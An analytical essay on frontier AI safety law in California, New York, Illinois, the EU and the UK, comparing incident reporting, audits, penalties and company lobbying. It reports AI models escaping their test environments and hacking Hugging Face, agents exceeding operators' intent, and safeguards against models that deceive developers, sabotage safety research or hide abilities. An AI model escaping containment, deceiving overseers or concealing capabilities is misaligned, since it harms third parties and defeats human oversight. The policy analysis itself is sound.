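A developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it finds that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must inform a suitable authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the office will publish an anonymized summary of them each year. Large developers also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

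California's special whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. A covered employee can report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Reports to journalists aren't protected. If an employee proves that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

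This leaves the most important choices to the company: where its thresholds lie, which tests it runs, which safeguards it applies and how much risk it will accept. It can revise these choices whenever it likes, as long as it then publishes its reasons. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said the legal minimum is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it and not violate it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

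### New York and Illinois

Newsom's signing statement called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's law was originally stricter, but amendments brought it closer to SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones. The amendments cut these maximums to $1 million and $3 million. They also replaced New York's definition of a large developer, which depended on computing power, with one based on revenue,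 according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours against California's 15 days. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, explains that the state also gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write rules. This power may be the more important difference because, depending on how far it extends, the office could specify how detailed a framework must be. That would bring New York closer to the supervision that Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind. The office and the state's Attorney General each enforce parts of the act against large developers, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

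In July 2026 Illinois became the third state with such a law, and the first to require large developers to hire an independent auditor to check their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state's disclosure and whistleblower rules start in 2027, but large developers have until January 1, 2028, to meet the framework and audit requirements (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). They must report incidents within 72 hours to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026).

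| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final text signed | September 29, 2025 | March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers |
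| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | A separate maximum for repeat violations |

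Lawyers disagree about how well these laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine considers them "substantially harmonized" and thinks they have created a national standard in practice, while Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork. This disagreement may not matter much for the framework itself, since one document could probably satisfy all three states. After an incident, a developer has to track several deadlines and agencies, although it can work to the shortest deadline.

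The Illinois audit could fill a serious gap, because California doesn't require anyone to check whether a company followed its own framework. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from companies' own reports to independent verification. The law also regulates auditors' access and the publication of their results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). But the chemical industry's experience with certification suggests that a compliance audit can only be as demanding as the rules it covers, so an Illinois auditor may find that a developer fully complied with a weak framework.

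### Auditors that nobody has to hire

California returned to outside assessment in September 2026, when Newsom signed two more bills. SB 813 provides for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems and models. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, says it puts one of the working group's main recommendations into law. A state agency will set requirements for these organizations' expertise and methods, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

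Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, and McNerney's office calls SB 813 a "voluntary flexible framework". Their immediate value is to customers, insurers and investors who want an assessment but have trouble telling a competent auditor from a lenient one. The laws could also make a later audit requirement easier to pass, because opponents could no longer argue that the state can't tell who is qualified. That is speculation, but safety frameworks followed a similar path from voluntary practice to legal duty.

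### When a model ships without its promised safeguard

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework that if a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help, only vetted customers will be able to use that ability. In February 2027, the developer finds that its new model can do this, but its system for vetting customers isn't ready. It releases the model to everyone anyway.

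In California, the Attorney General can sue the developer for up to $1 million because it failed to comply with its own framework. If the developer writes in its transparency report that it applied the required safeguards, that is probably a second violation, since it could hardly have believed this in good faith. The act doesn't define how to count violations, so a court would have to decide whether to count one per release or one per day. Customers can't sue under this part of the act, and its penalty clause doesn't let the Attorney General have the model withdrawn.

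New York's amended act closely tracks California's, so the developer would probably be liable there too. Illinois's framework duty would not yet apply. If the same thing happened in February 2028, the developer would also have to be audited. The auditor should notice the missing safeguard but might not report on it until months after the release. None of the three states would require the release itself to be reported as an incident if nobody was harmed and the model didn't deceive its developer.

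The fines would hardly affect the decision. If waiting for the vetting system had taken three months and the model earns $100 million a month, the developer would have lost $300 million in revenue. Fines for two violations in California and a first one in New York would total at most $3 million, or 1% of that. A developer that keeps its promise under these laws probably does so because it fears publicity, an investigation or losing its employees' trust.

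The company could also avoid the violation. If it deletes the promise from its framework on January 31 and releases the model on February 1, it hasn't broken the framework in force at release. It would have 30 days, until March 2, to publish the new version and explain the change, but the law wouldn't require it to keep the safeguard. The transparency report is due on the day of release, so attentive readers might notice the change before March 2.

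### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it. In February 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this level triggered special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have applied them before release.

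OpenAI replied that the safeguards weren't required. It had said in its safety report on the model that they apply only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

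The two sides agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about what OpenAI had promised. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also doubted that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and less capable OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for working without help. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgment. Even under OpenAI's reading, its duty depended on a condition that only OpenAI could assess.

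Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and thought the wording was unambiguous. The California Legislature's analysis lists Encode as a sponsor of SB 53, so he isn't neutral, but a sponsor also knows what the bill was for. The Attorney General's office declined to confirm or deny an investigation. There seems to be no public ruling on the allegation, but that doesn't mean the office rejected it.

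In September 2026 the Midas Project made a second allegation, which depends less on interpretation. OpenAI had committed in its Frontier Governance Framework, its document on legal compliance, to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to give each risk a tier from one to three. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, the final GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had instead assessed the last two under its Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says doesn't include loss of control.

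OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance and pointed to the different purposes of its two frameworks, but that doesn't explain why the tiers are missing. If OpenAI never assigned them, it seems not to have followed its framework. If it assigned them but didn't publish them, it may still have breached the duty to summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases a model. OpenAI's best defense might be that its published evaluations contain the same information under other headings, though it would be hard to argue this about loss of control.

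### A cyberattack outside the act

SB 53 apparently didn't require OpenAI to report the most serious known incident of 2026. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from an environment where the company was testing their hacking ability, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. According to KQED, the act requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

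The second part of that explanation is debatable. The exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. A lawyer could argue that the attack was a reportable incident because the models used deception against OpenAI's controls in a way that raised catastrophic risk. But the general view was that the act didn't apply, and in August OpenAI asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation.

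Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he sued OpenAI under two much older laws, one against unfair competition and one against public nuisances. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment, after assuring the public that such tests took place under strict control and constant oversight.

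OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out his company over a problem every major AI lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since. No court has ruled on the claims, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

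The older laws give Bonta powers that SB 53's penalty clause does not. He is asking the court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models and to make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also wants $2,500 for each violation from each defendant. At that rate, 400 violations by one defendant would equal the maximum fine for a single breach of SB 53, and a court that counted every misled user separately would quickly pass that number. SB 53 expressly leaves such remedies in place, so a developer can't assume that carefully following its own framework will protect it if its models do damage.

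### Can a company still retreat from its promises?

Supporters of codification hope it will stop companies from backsliding. SB 53 makes it harder for a company to quietly ignore a promise that is still on its website, because an employee or a watchdog can now report the discrepancy to the Attorney General. A large developer also can't stop publishing a framework when the framework becomes inconvenient.

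A company can still lower its standards under SB 53. Less than two months after the act took effect, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. OpenAI's exception for careless rivals doesn't show the same limit of the law, because it predates the act.

OpenAI's use of a separate document for its legal duties could also mean that the law no longer covers some of its promises. In its first allegation, the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as legally binding. Three months later, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, which applies what the company calls the "relevant parts" of that approach. If only the newer document counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework is voluntary again. A court might disagree, because the act covers any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk that the company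 publishes to meet its duty, and which documents qualify may be open to dispute. There is no public evidence that the first allegation caused OpenAI to separate the documents, and the company also had to meet European rules.

### Does the law reward vague frameworks?

The opposing claim is that codification makes frameworks worse by discouraging specific promises, which are easier to enforce. Imagine two developers that release equally dangerous models with the same weak safeguards. One had promised to restrict hacking abilities to vetted customers, and the other to take "appropriate measures". The Attorney General has a simple case against the first, but to win against the second he has to prove that no reasonable person could call its measures appropriate. SB 53 may therefore strengthen the preference for vague wording that securities law already encourages.

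The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute gives this argument some support, since unclear wording gave OpenAI a defense. The strength of the incentive is less certain. The maximum fine of $1 million gives a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars little financial reason to rewrite its framework, although its lawyers may care more about an embarrassing lawsuit than about the fine. Vagueness also has disadvantages, since reviewers give vague frameworks low grades, and customers, employees and other governments may want detail. A framework with no real content might even break the law, because a developer must describe how it defines its thresholds and can be fined for failing to publish a compliant document. No court has yet decided how much detail that requires.

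Higher fines alone would make the problem worse. They would give a company more reason to keep its promises, but also more reason to make fewer of them. Requiring a regulator to approve the framework, which California does not do, would address this by letting an official reject a phrase like "appropriate measures" and ask what the measures are. The regulator would need staff who understand frontier models well enough to judge the answer, and those people are hard to hire on a government salary.

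No published study appears to compare frameworks from before and after SB 53 took effect and isolate the law's influence. Such a study could count the promises in each version that an outsider could check, such as named tests, numerical thresholds and deadlines. A comparison group would be hard to find, since the act applied to all the large developers on the same day. Researchers could instead compare the framework each company publishes to comply with the act with its voluntary one. If the law rewards vagueness, the compliance framework should become vaguer over time while the voluntary one does not.

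One such comparison, between OpenAI's two frameworks, suggests the opposite. OpenAI's legal framework commits it to tiers for loss of control, a risk that its voluntary framework reportedly doesn't assess. California's SB 53 probably isn't the reason, because it leaves such choices to the developer, while the EU's code of practice names the same four risks and calls for companies to define tiers for them. This suggests that a law can produce specific promises if it specifies what they must cover. It doesn't ensure that the company will keep them, as the missing tiers in OpenAI's system cards suggest.

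From 2028, the Illinois audits may give companies less reason to write vague frameworks. An auditor who has to judge whether a company took "appropriate measures" can either accept the company's opinion or report that the promise is too vague to check. Such a report could embarrass the company, but auditors may prefer to accept its opinion because the company hires them.

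## How does the pressure differ in the European Union and the United Kingdom?

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to have a safety framework but let them decide most of its content. EU law obliges developers to assess and reduce serious risks, and a regulator can judge whether they have done enough. The United Kingdom has no comparable law. Its government promised one in 2024, but in early December 2026 the government still relied on developers to voluntarily let a state institute test their models.

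### What the AI Act requires

The EU adopted the AI Act before the accompanying code of practice existed. The act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. Anyone who puts such a model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

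Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose abilities are advanced enough to threaten health, safety, public security or fundamental rights on a large scale. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, belongs in this category. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold to the category. Developers of these models must test them, including by simulated attacks, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from intruders. The act doesn't specify which tests to run or what level of risk is acceptable.

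These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### A code to fill in the law

The Commission published the code of practice on July 10, 2025, about ten weeks after the act's deadline and three weeks before the duties took effect. Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting. They produced three drafts before the final text and took comments from about 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, copyright holders and campaigners. Developers also had separate workshops with the drafters, and some campaigners complained that this gave them privileged access. During the drafting, companies could no longer prevent the law, but they could still try to influence what compliance would involve.

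The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only developers of models with systemic risk need the safety chapter, which asks them to:

- write a safety framework and give the regulator, the Commission's AI Office, a copy
- assess at least four risks, namely chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation
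- define tiers for each risk and decide before release whether the remaining danger is acceptable
- send the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time of release
- have independent outsiders evaluate the model, with some exceptions
- report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm

Much of this resembles what the leading developers already had in their own frameworks, but the code is stricter than California's law in several places. If someone steals a model's weights, a signatory has five days to send the AI Office a first report. California requires a report on such a theft only if it leads to death or injury, and allows 15 days. The code lets each company decide what level of risk is acceptable, although the AI Office can challenge that decision under the act.

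### Signing, partly signing and refusing

A company that signs can use the code to show it complies with the act. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and it must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that refuses must use other adequate means to show it complies. The Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with the code and explain the gaps, and warns that the company may receive more requests for information.

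Suppose demonstrating compliance costs a company 10 through the code and 25 another way. The company should refuse to sign only if the code's additional demands would cost more than 15. The law applies whether or not the company signs, so refusing to sign the code is a much smaller act of defiance than refusing to join the White House accord.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all three chapters. Google signed but complained that the act and the code could slow AI development in Europe, and worried about copyright rules and the exposure of trade secrets. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the act's transparency and copyright duties. It said it supported AI safety but called other parts of the act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach. xAI's signature is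 weak evidence of the quality of its precautions, since the Future of Life Institute's reviewers later gave its framework the lowest grade of the five American developers.

Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. He also argued that it would hold back frontier models in Europe and hurt European companies that wanted to build on them.

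Kaplan had a point that the code goes beyond the act. The act's article on systemic risk requires adversarial testing but doesn't say that outsiders must do it, whereas the code normally calls for independent evaluators. Yet ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the use of outside experts as an obligation under the act when she spoke to reporters in Lisbon. If officials use the code to interpret the act, a company that refuses to sign may have to do much the same work anyway. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies, similarly writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects a developer to sign the code or comply with its three chapters in another way.

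### Brussels begins to ask questions

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. In the earlier example, a developer gained $300 million by releasing a model without its promised safeguard, far more than the state fines it risked. An EU fine near the maximum would make the same decision unprofitable. The Commission could also order the developer to withdraw the model, a remedy that California's penalty clause doesn't provide.

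These powers are useful only if officials can tell when a model is unsafe. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Mätzler reports that the AI Office also appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. One set went to developers and covered security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the office.

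It is a little unclear how binding these requests were. The act lets the Commission fine a developer of a general-purpose model for failing to answer a request for information, but the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, information requests are legally binding in general, but a company may ignore a simple request about an AI system. If it does answer, it risks a fine for a misleading reply. In practice a developer has a good reason to reply, because the office can evaluate the model itself if the information is insufficient.

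The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen later confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She thought that companies' warnings about their own technology might be partly marketing, but said that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

On November 6 the AI Office sent both companies further questions about models that had escaped their test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told ECO and other reporters that the companies had reported incidents as the act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. The office was still analyzing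 the replies to its first requests, and she mentioned formal investigations as a possible next step. No frontier developer seems to have faced a fine or market restriction by early December.

In the first four months, the EU had obtained some incident reports and answers but had not yet visibly changed how anyone builds or releases a model. Four months is too short to conclude that enforcement is weak.

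### What the EU postponed

The EU has also been willing to delay parts of its AI Act after passing it. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the act, took effect on July 27, 2026. According to the National Law Review, it postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission had argued that companies could not prepare because the technical standards were not ready.

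The amendments did not move the August 2026 start of enforcement for general-purpose models. They added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

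In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause that would also have covered general-purpose models. Kaplan cited their letter when Meta refused to sign the code. Companies that use AI in hiring or sell it in medical devices got a delay, but frontier developers didn't. One possible reason is that the code already explained how frontier developers could comply, so they couldn't complain as easily about missing standards. This suggests that a voluntary code can protect a law from delay as well as help companies avoid legislation. But the delay also gives companies some reason to hope that persistent lobbying will postpone other parts of the act.

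### The British bill that never came

The UK began with voluntary access to developers' models. When it held the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the Conservative government did not want to legislate quickly for a technology it didn't yet understand, and its new AI Safety Institute was supposed to gather the evidence. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* explained that governments needed to understand AI better before they could develop effective policy and regulation. Access was therefore meant to prepare for later rules, not necessarily to replace them.

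Critics soon doubted that voluntary testing would be enough. In May 2024 the House of Commons science committee asked the next government to name any developer that didn't submit its models for testing before release, according to Professional Security's *MPs on AI*. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, went further in *Safety first?*, arguing that the government's AI Safety Institute could not give adequate assurance without statutory powers.

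Labour won the general election that July. Its manifesto had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the new government made a similar commitment in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for legislation. By October 2026 it had not introduced such a law, according to *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament. Press reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* said the bill was meant to make companies' existing safety commitments legally binding, which is the simplest form of codification. It would also have turned the AI Safety Institute into a body at arm's length from ministers.

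Instead the government changed its emphasis and, in February 2025, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. Technology secretary Peter Kyle wrote to a committee chair that the name better reflected its focus on risks such as weapons and cyberattacks (Kyle, 2025). That July a member of Parliament asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. The minister answered that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use" (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Under that approach a health regulator supervises AI in hospitals, for example, but nobody has a general power over the company that trains the model.

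A minister gave much the same answer in May 2026, when a member of Parliament asked whether voluntary commitments made through the institute were insufficient. The minister pointed first to existing rules at the point of use and then to new powers over chatbots, according to a transcript on Westminster Brief. Those powers come from the Crime and Policing Act 2026 and mainly concern illegal AI-generated content. The government had not used them by October, according to Rough.

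That summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke out of tests and attacked other companies, put more pressure on ministers. In a statement to Parliament on September 7, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described agents that had gone beyond what their operators intended (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). One of the reported cases came from the AI Security Institute. But the measures Narayan announced did not include a frontier AI bill.

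A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a new regulator. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), deals mainly with discrimination, privacy and people's inability to get redress, so the committee's case for a law doesn't depend on AI causing a catastrophe. The committee wants to ban the most dangerous uses and place more responsibility on developers. It says developers can too easily pass liability to the organizations that use their systems. In *AI & Human Rights*, the lawyers Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) write that the government's reply was due by November 14. They warn that one regulator for every sector might lack specialist knowledge of how each sector uses AI.

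Narayan kept the possibility of legislation open. He told the chair of the Commons business committee on September 23 that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but not to rely on law alone. The most concrete proposal was to explore changes to a cybersecurity bill already in progress. These changes might cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

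That is a legislative threat, but a vague one, with no text, date or penalty. Developers have also seen the government leave a more specific promise unfulfilled for two years. British ministers have less excuse than a US senator for not carrying out their threats, because a government with a large majority in the Commons doesn't need 60 votes in a hostile chamber.

### What did Britain get from voluntary access?

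The AI Security Institute has given the government knowledge it probably couldn't have got elsewhere. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart published the results of joint pre-release tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2025 both companies credited the institute with finding ways around their safeguards, and they then fixed some of these weaknesses. Narayan also drew on its tests to tell Parliament that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. By October 2026 the institute had more than a hundred technical experts, and the government then promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

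The institute still needs permission to access models, and most of the developers that promised it access at Bletchley were slow to provide it. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reports that in 2026 the White House barred Britain from access to the latest American models, then reversed the ban after Narayan lobbied against it. The Cabinet Office says only that testing was under way "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". If LBC's account is right, the US government may be able to stop developers from giving Britain access even when they want to.

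A British statute would only partly solve this problem. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in the UK, but it couldn't easily compel an American company to hand over a model it hadn't released there, especially if the US government objected. Parliament could still require the company to report incidents, and it could empower a regulator to stop sales. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 18, 2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's work but found that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

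The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The bill would create a regulator separate from the institute, with powers to pause risky training, delay or forbid a release, and require independent checks of safety claims, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. With the two bodies separate, companies may share more with the institute because it can't fine them, but the regulator would need some way to learn what the institute found.

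In his October speech, Narayan argued that a state needs expert institutions as well as laws. He recalled that early laws against child labor in factories achieved little until Parliament created an inspectorate in 1833, at first with only four inspectors. His example also supports giving experts legal powers, because those inspectors had a statute to enforce and a right to enter factories. The AI Security Institute has more experts than the EU's evaluation unit had staff when enforcement began, but it has no legal power to make a developer do anything.

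### Did access take the place of a law?

Fleckinger and Glachant's model offers one explanation for the missing bill. When companies let the state test their AI models, a law would add less, so ministers put less effort into passing one. Ministers may also fear losing the goodwill that testing depends on if they introduce a bill. The minister's answer in May 2026 is weak evidence for this explanation, because it responded to a direct question about voluntary commitments by defending the current system on the basis of other laws, not the institute's access.

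There are other plausible explanations. The government wanted AI companies to invest in Britain, and the Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay aligned with the new Trump administration. If that was the main reason, Britain might have had no frontier law even if the institute had never tested a model. Cabinet papers could help settle the question, and so could ministers' behavior when access fails. A government that treats access as a substitute for a law should want legislation more when it loses access. Narayan reportedly lobbied to regain access when Washington imposed its ban. In September he also said the government was considering other interventions, but LBC gives no date for the start of the ban, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right.

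Access seems to have had opposite effects on ministers and Parliament. It gave ministers something to do while they waited, but it also produced public evidence of fast-growing capabilities, and members of Parliament now cite the institute's dependence on goodwill as a reason for a law.

In late November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham acknowledged that the current approach might not always be enough, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). He proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. It would cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and protection against misuse. Meanwhile, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluations, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

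By December 2 the government had decided to put international agreement before dedicated domestic legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Less than two weeks earlier, the business committee had warned that the search for an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. The government has a reasonable argument, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese and one medium-sized country has limited influence over them. But an agreement among G20 members could take years, and developers face no new legal duty in Britain in the meantime.

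### The same companies under both regimes

Comparing the EU with Britain doesn't isolate the effect of the AI Act, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google operate in both places and a developer usually trains one model for the whole world. If a developer adds a safeguard to satisfy EU regulators, British users probably get it too, so similar conduct in the two markets doesn't show that the act has no effect. Better safeguards everywhere wouldn't show that the act caused them either, since the same companies also face pressure from California, their customers and American investigators. The EU is also a much larger market, so it would have more influence than Britain even if their laws were identical.

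The comparison is more informative about things a company can do differently in each place, such as releasing a model later, leaving out a feature, or giving one authority more information than the other. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Regulation can therefore affect availability, although Meta's complaint was largely about data protection. Researchers could also compare the incident reports the AI Office receives with what developers tell the AI Security Institute, if both bodies published enough about what they receive.

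The best test would be a case in which the AI Office and the British institute both concluded that a new model was unsafe and its developer disagreed. The Commission could order the developer to keep the model off the EU market, while the institute could only try to persuade the developer. If the developer released the model in Britain but not in the EU, the law would be the likely reason. If it withheld the model from both, outsiders would have to work out whether the institute had persuaded it or it didn't want to maintain two versions.

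## Which laws have the companies opposed, and which have they asked for?

Frontier developers lobby on many of the laws that would bind them, and some of their letters to officials are public. The record is fullest in California, where Governor Newsom vetoed one frontier AI bill in 2024 and signed a milder one in 2025. OpenAI opposed the 2024 bill and supported the 2025 bill only after Newsom signed it, yet in September 2026 it asked Congress for mandatory rules. Anthropic asked for changes to the 2024 bill, gave the revised version qualified support, and endorsed the 2025 bill before it became law.

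### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener's first bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Before training a model, the bill required developers to have protection against intruders, a way to shut the model down completely, and a written safety protocol clear enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.

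If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or put the public in imminent danger, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, a first penalty could reach $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop a violation before it did harm.

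SB 1047 would also have let the state judge whether a company's precautions were good enough, a question that SB 53 mostly leaves to the company.

### Two letters on the same day

On August 21, 2024, a week before the final votes on California's SB 1047, OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote to state officials about the bill. OpenAI (2024) opposed it, arguing that biological and nuclear weapons are matters of national security, that federal agencies have the necessary experts, and that states would compete with those agencies for scarce staff. It preferred federal rules to "a patchwork of state laws" and warned that companies might leave California.

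The letter also listed the voluntary commitments that OpenAI and others had made to the White House in 2023 as one of the federal efforts already under way. OpenAI was using its commitments as part of an argument against a law, but this doesn't show that it made them for that purpose a year earlier.

Wiener answered that OpenAI's letter "doesn’t criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was a little unfair, because OpenAI did object to state agencies enforcing rules about weapons. But it didn't claim that any of the required precautions was unworkable.

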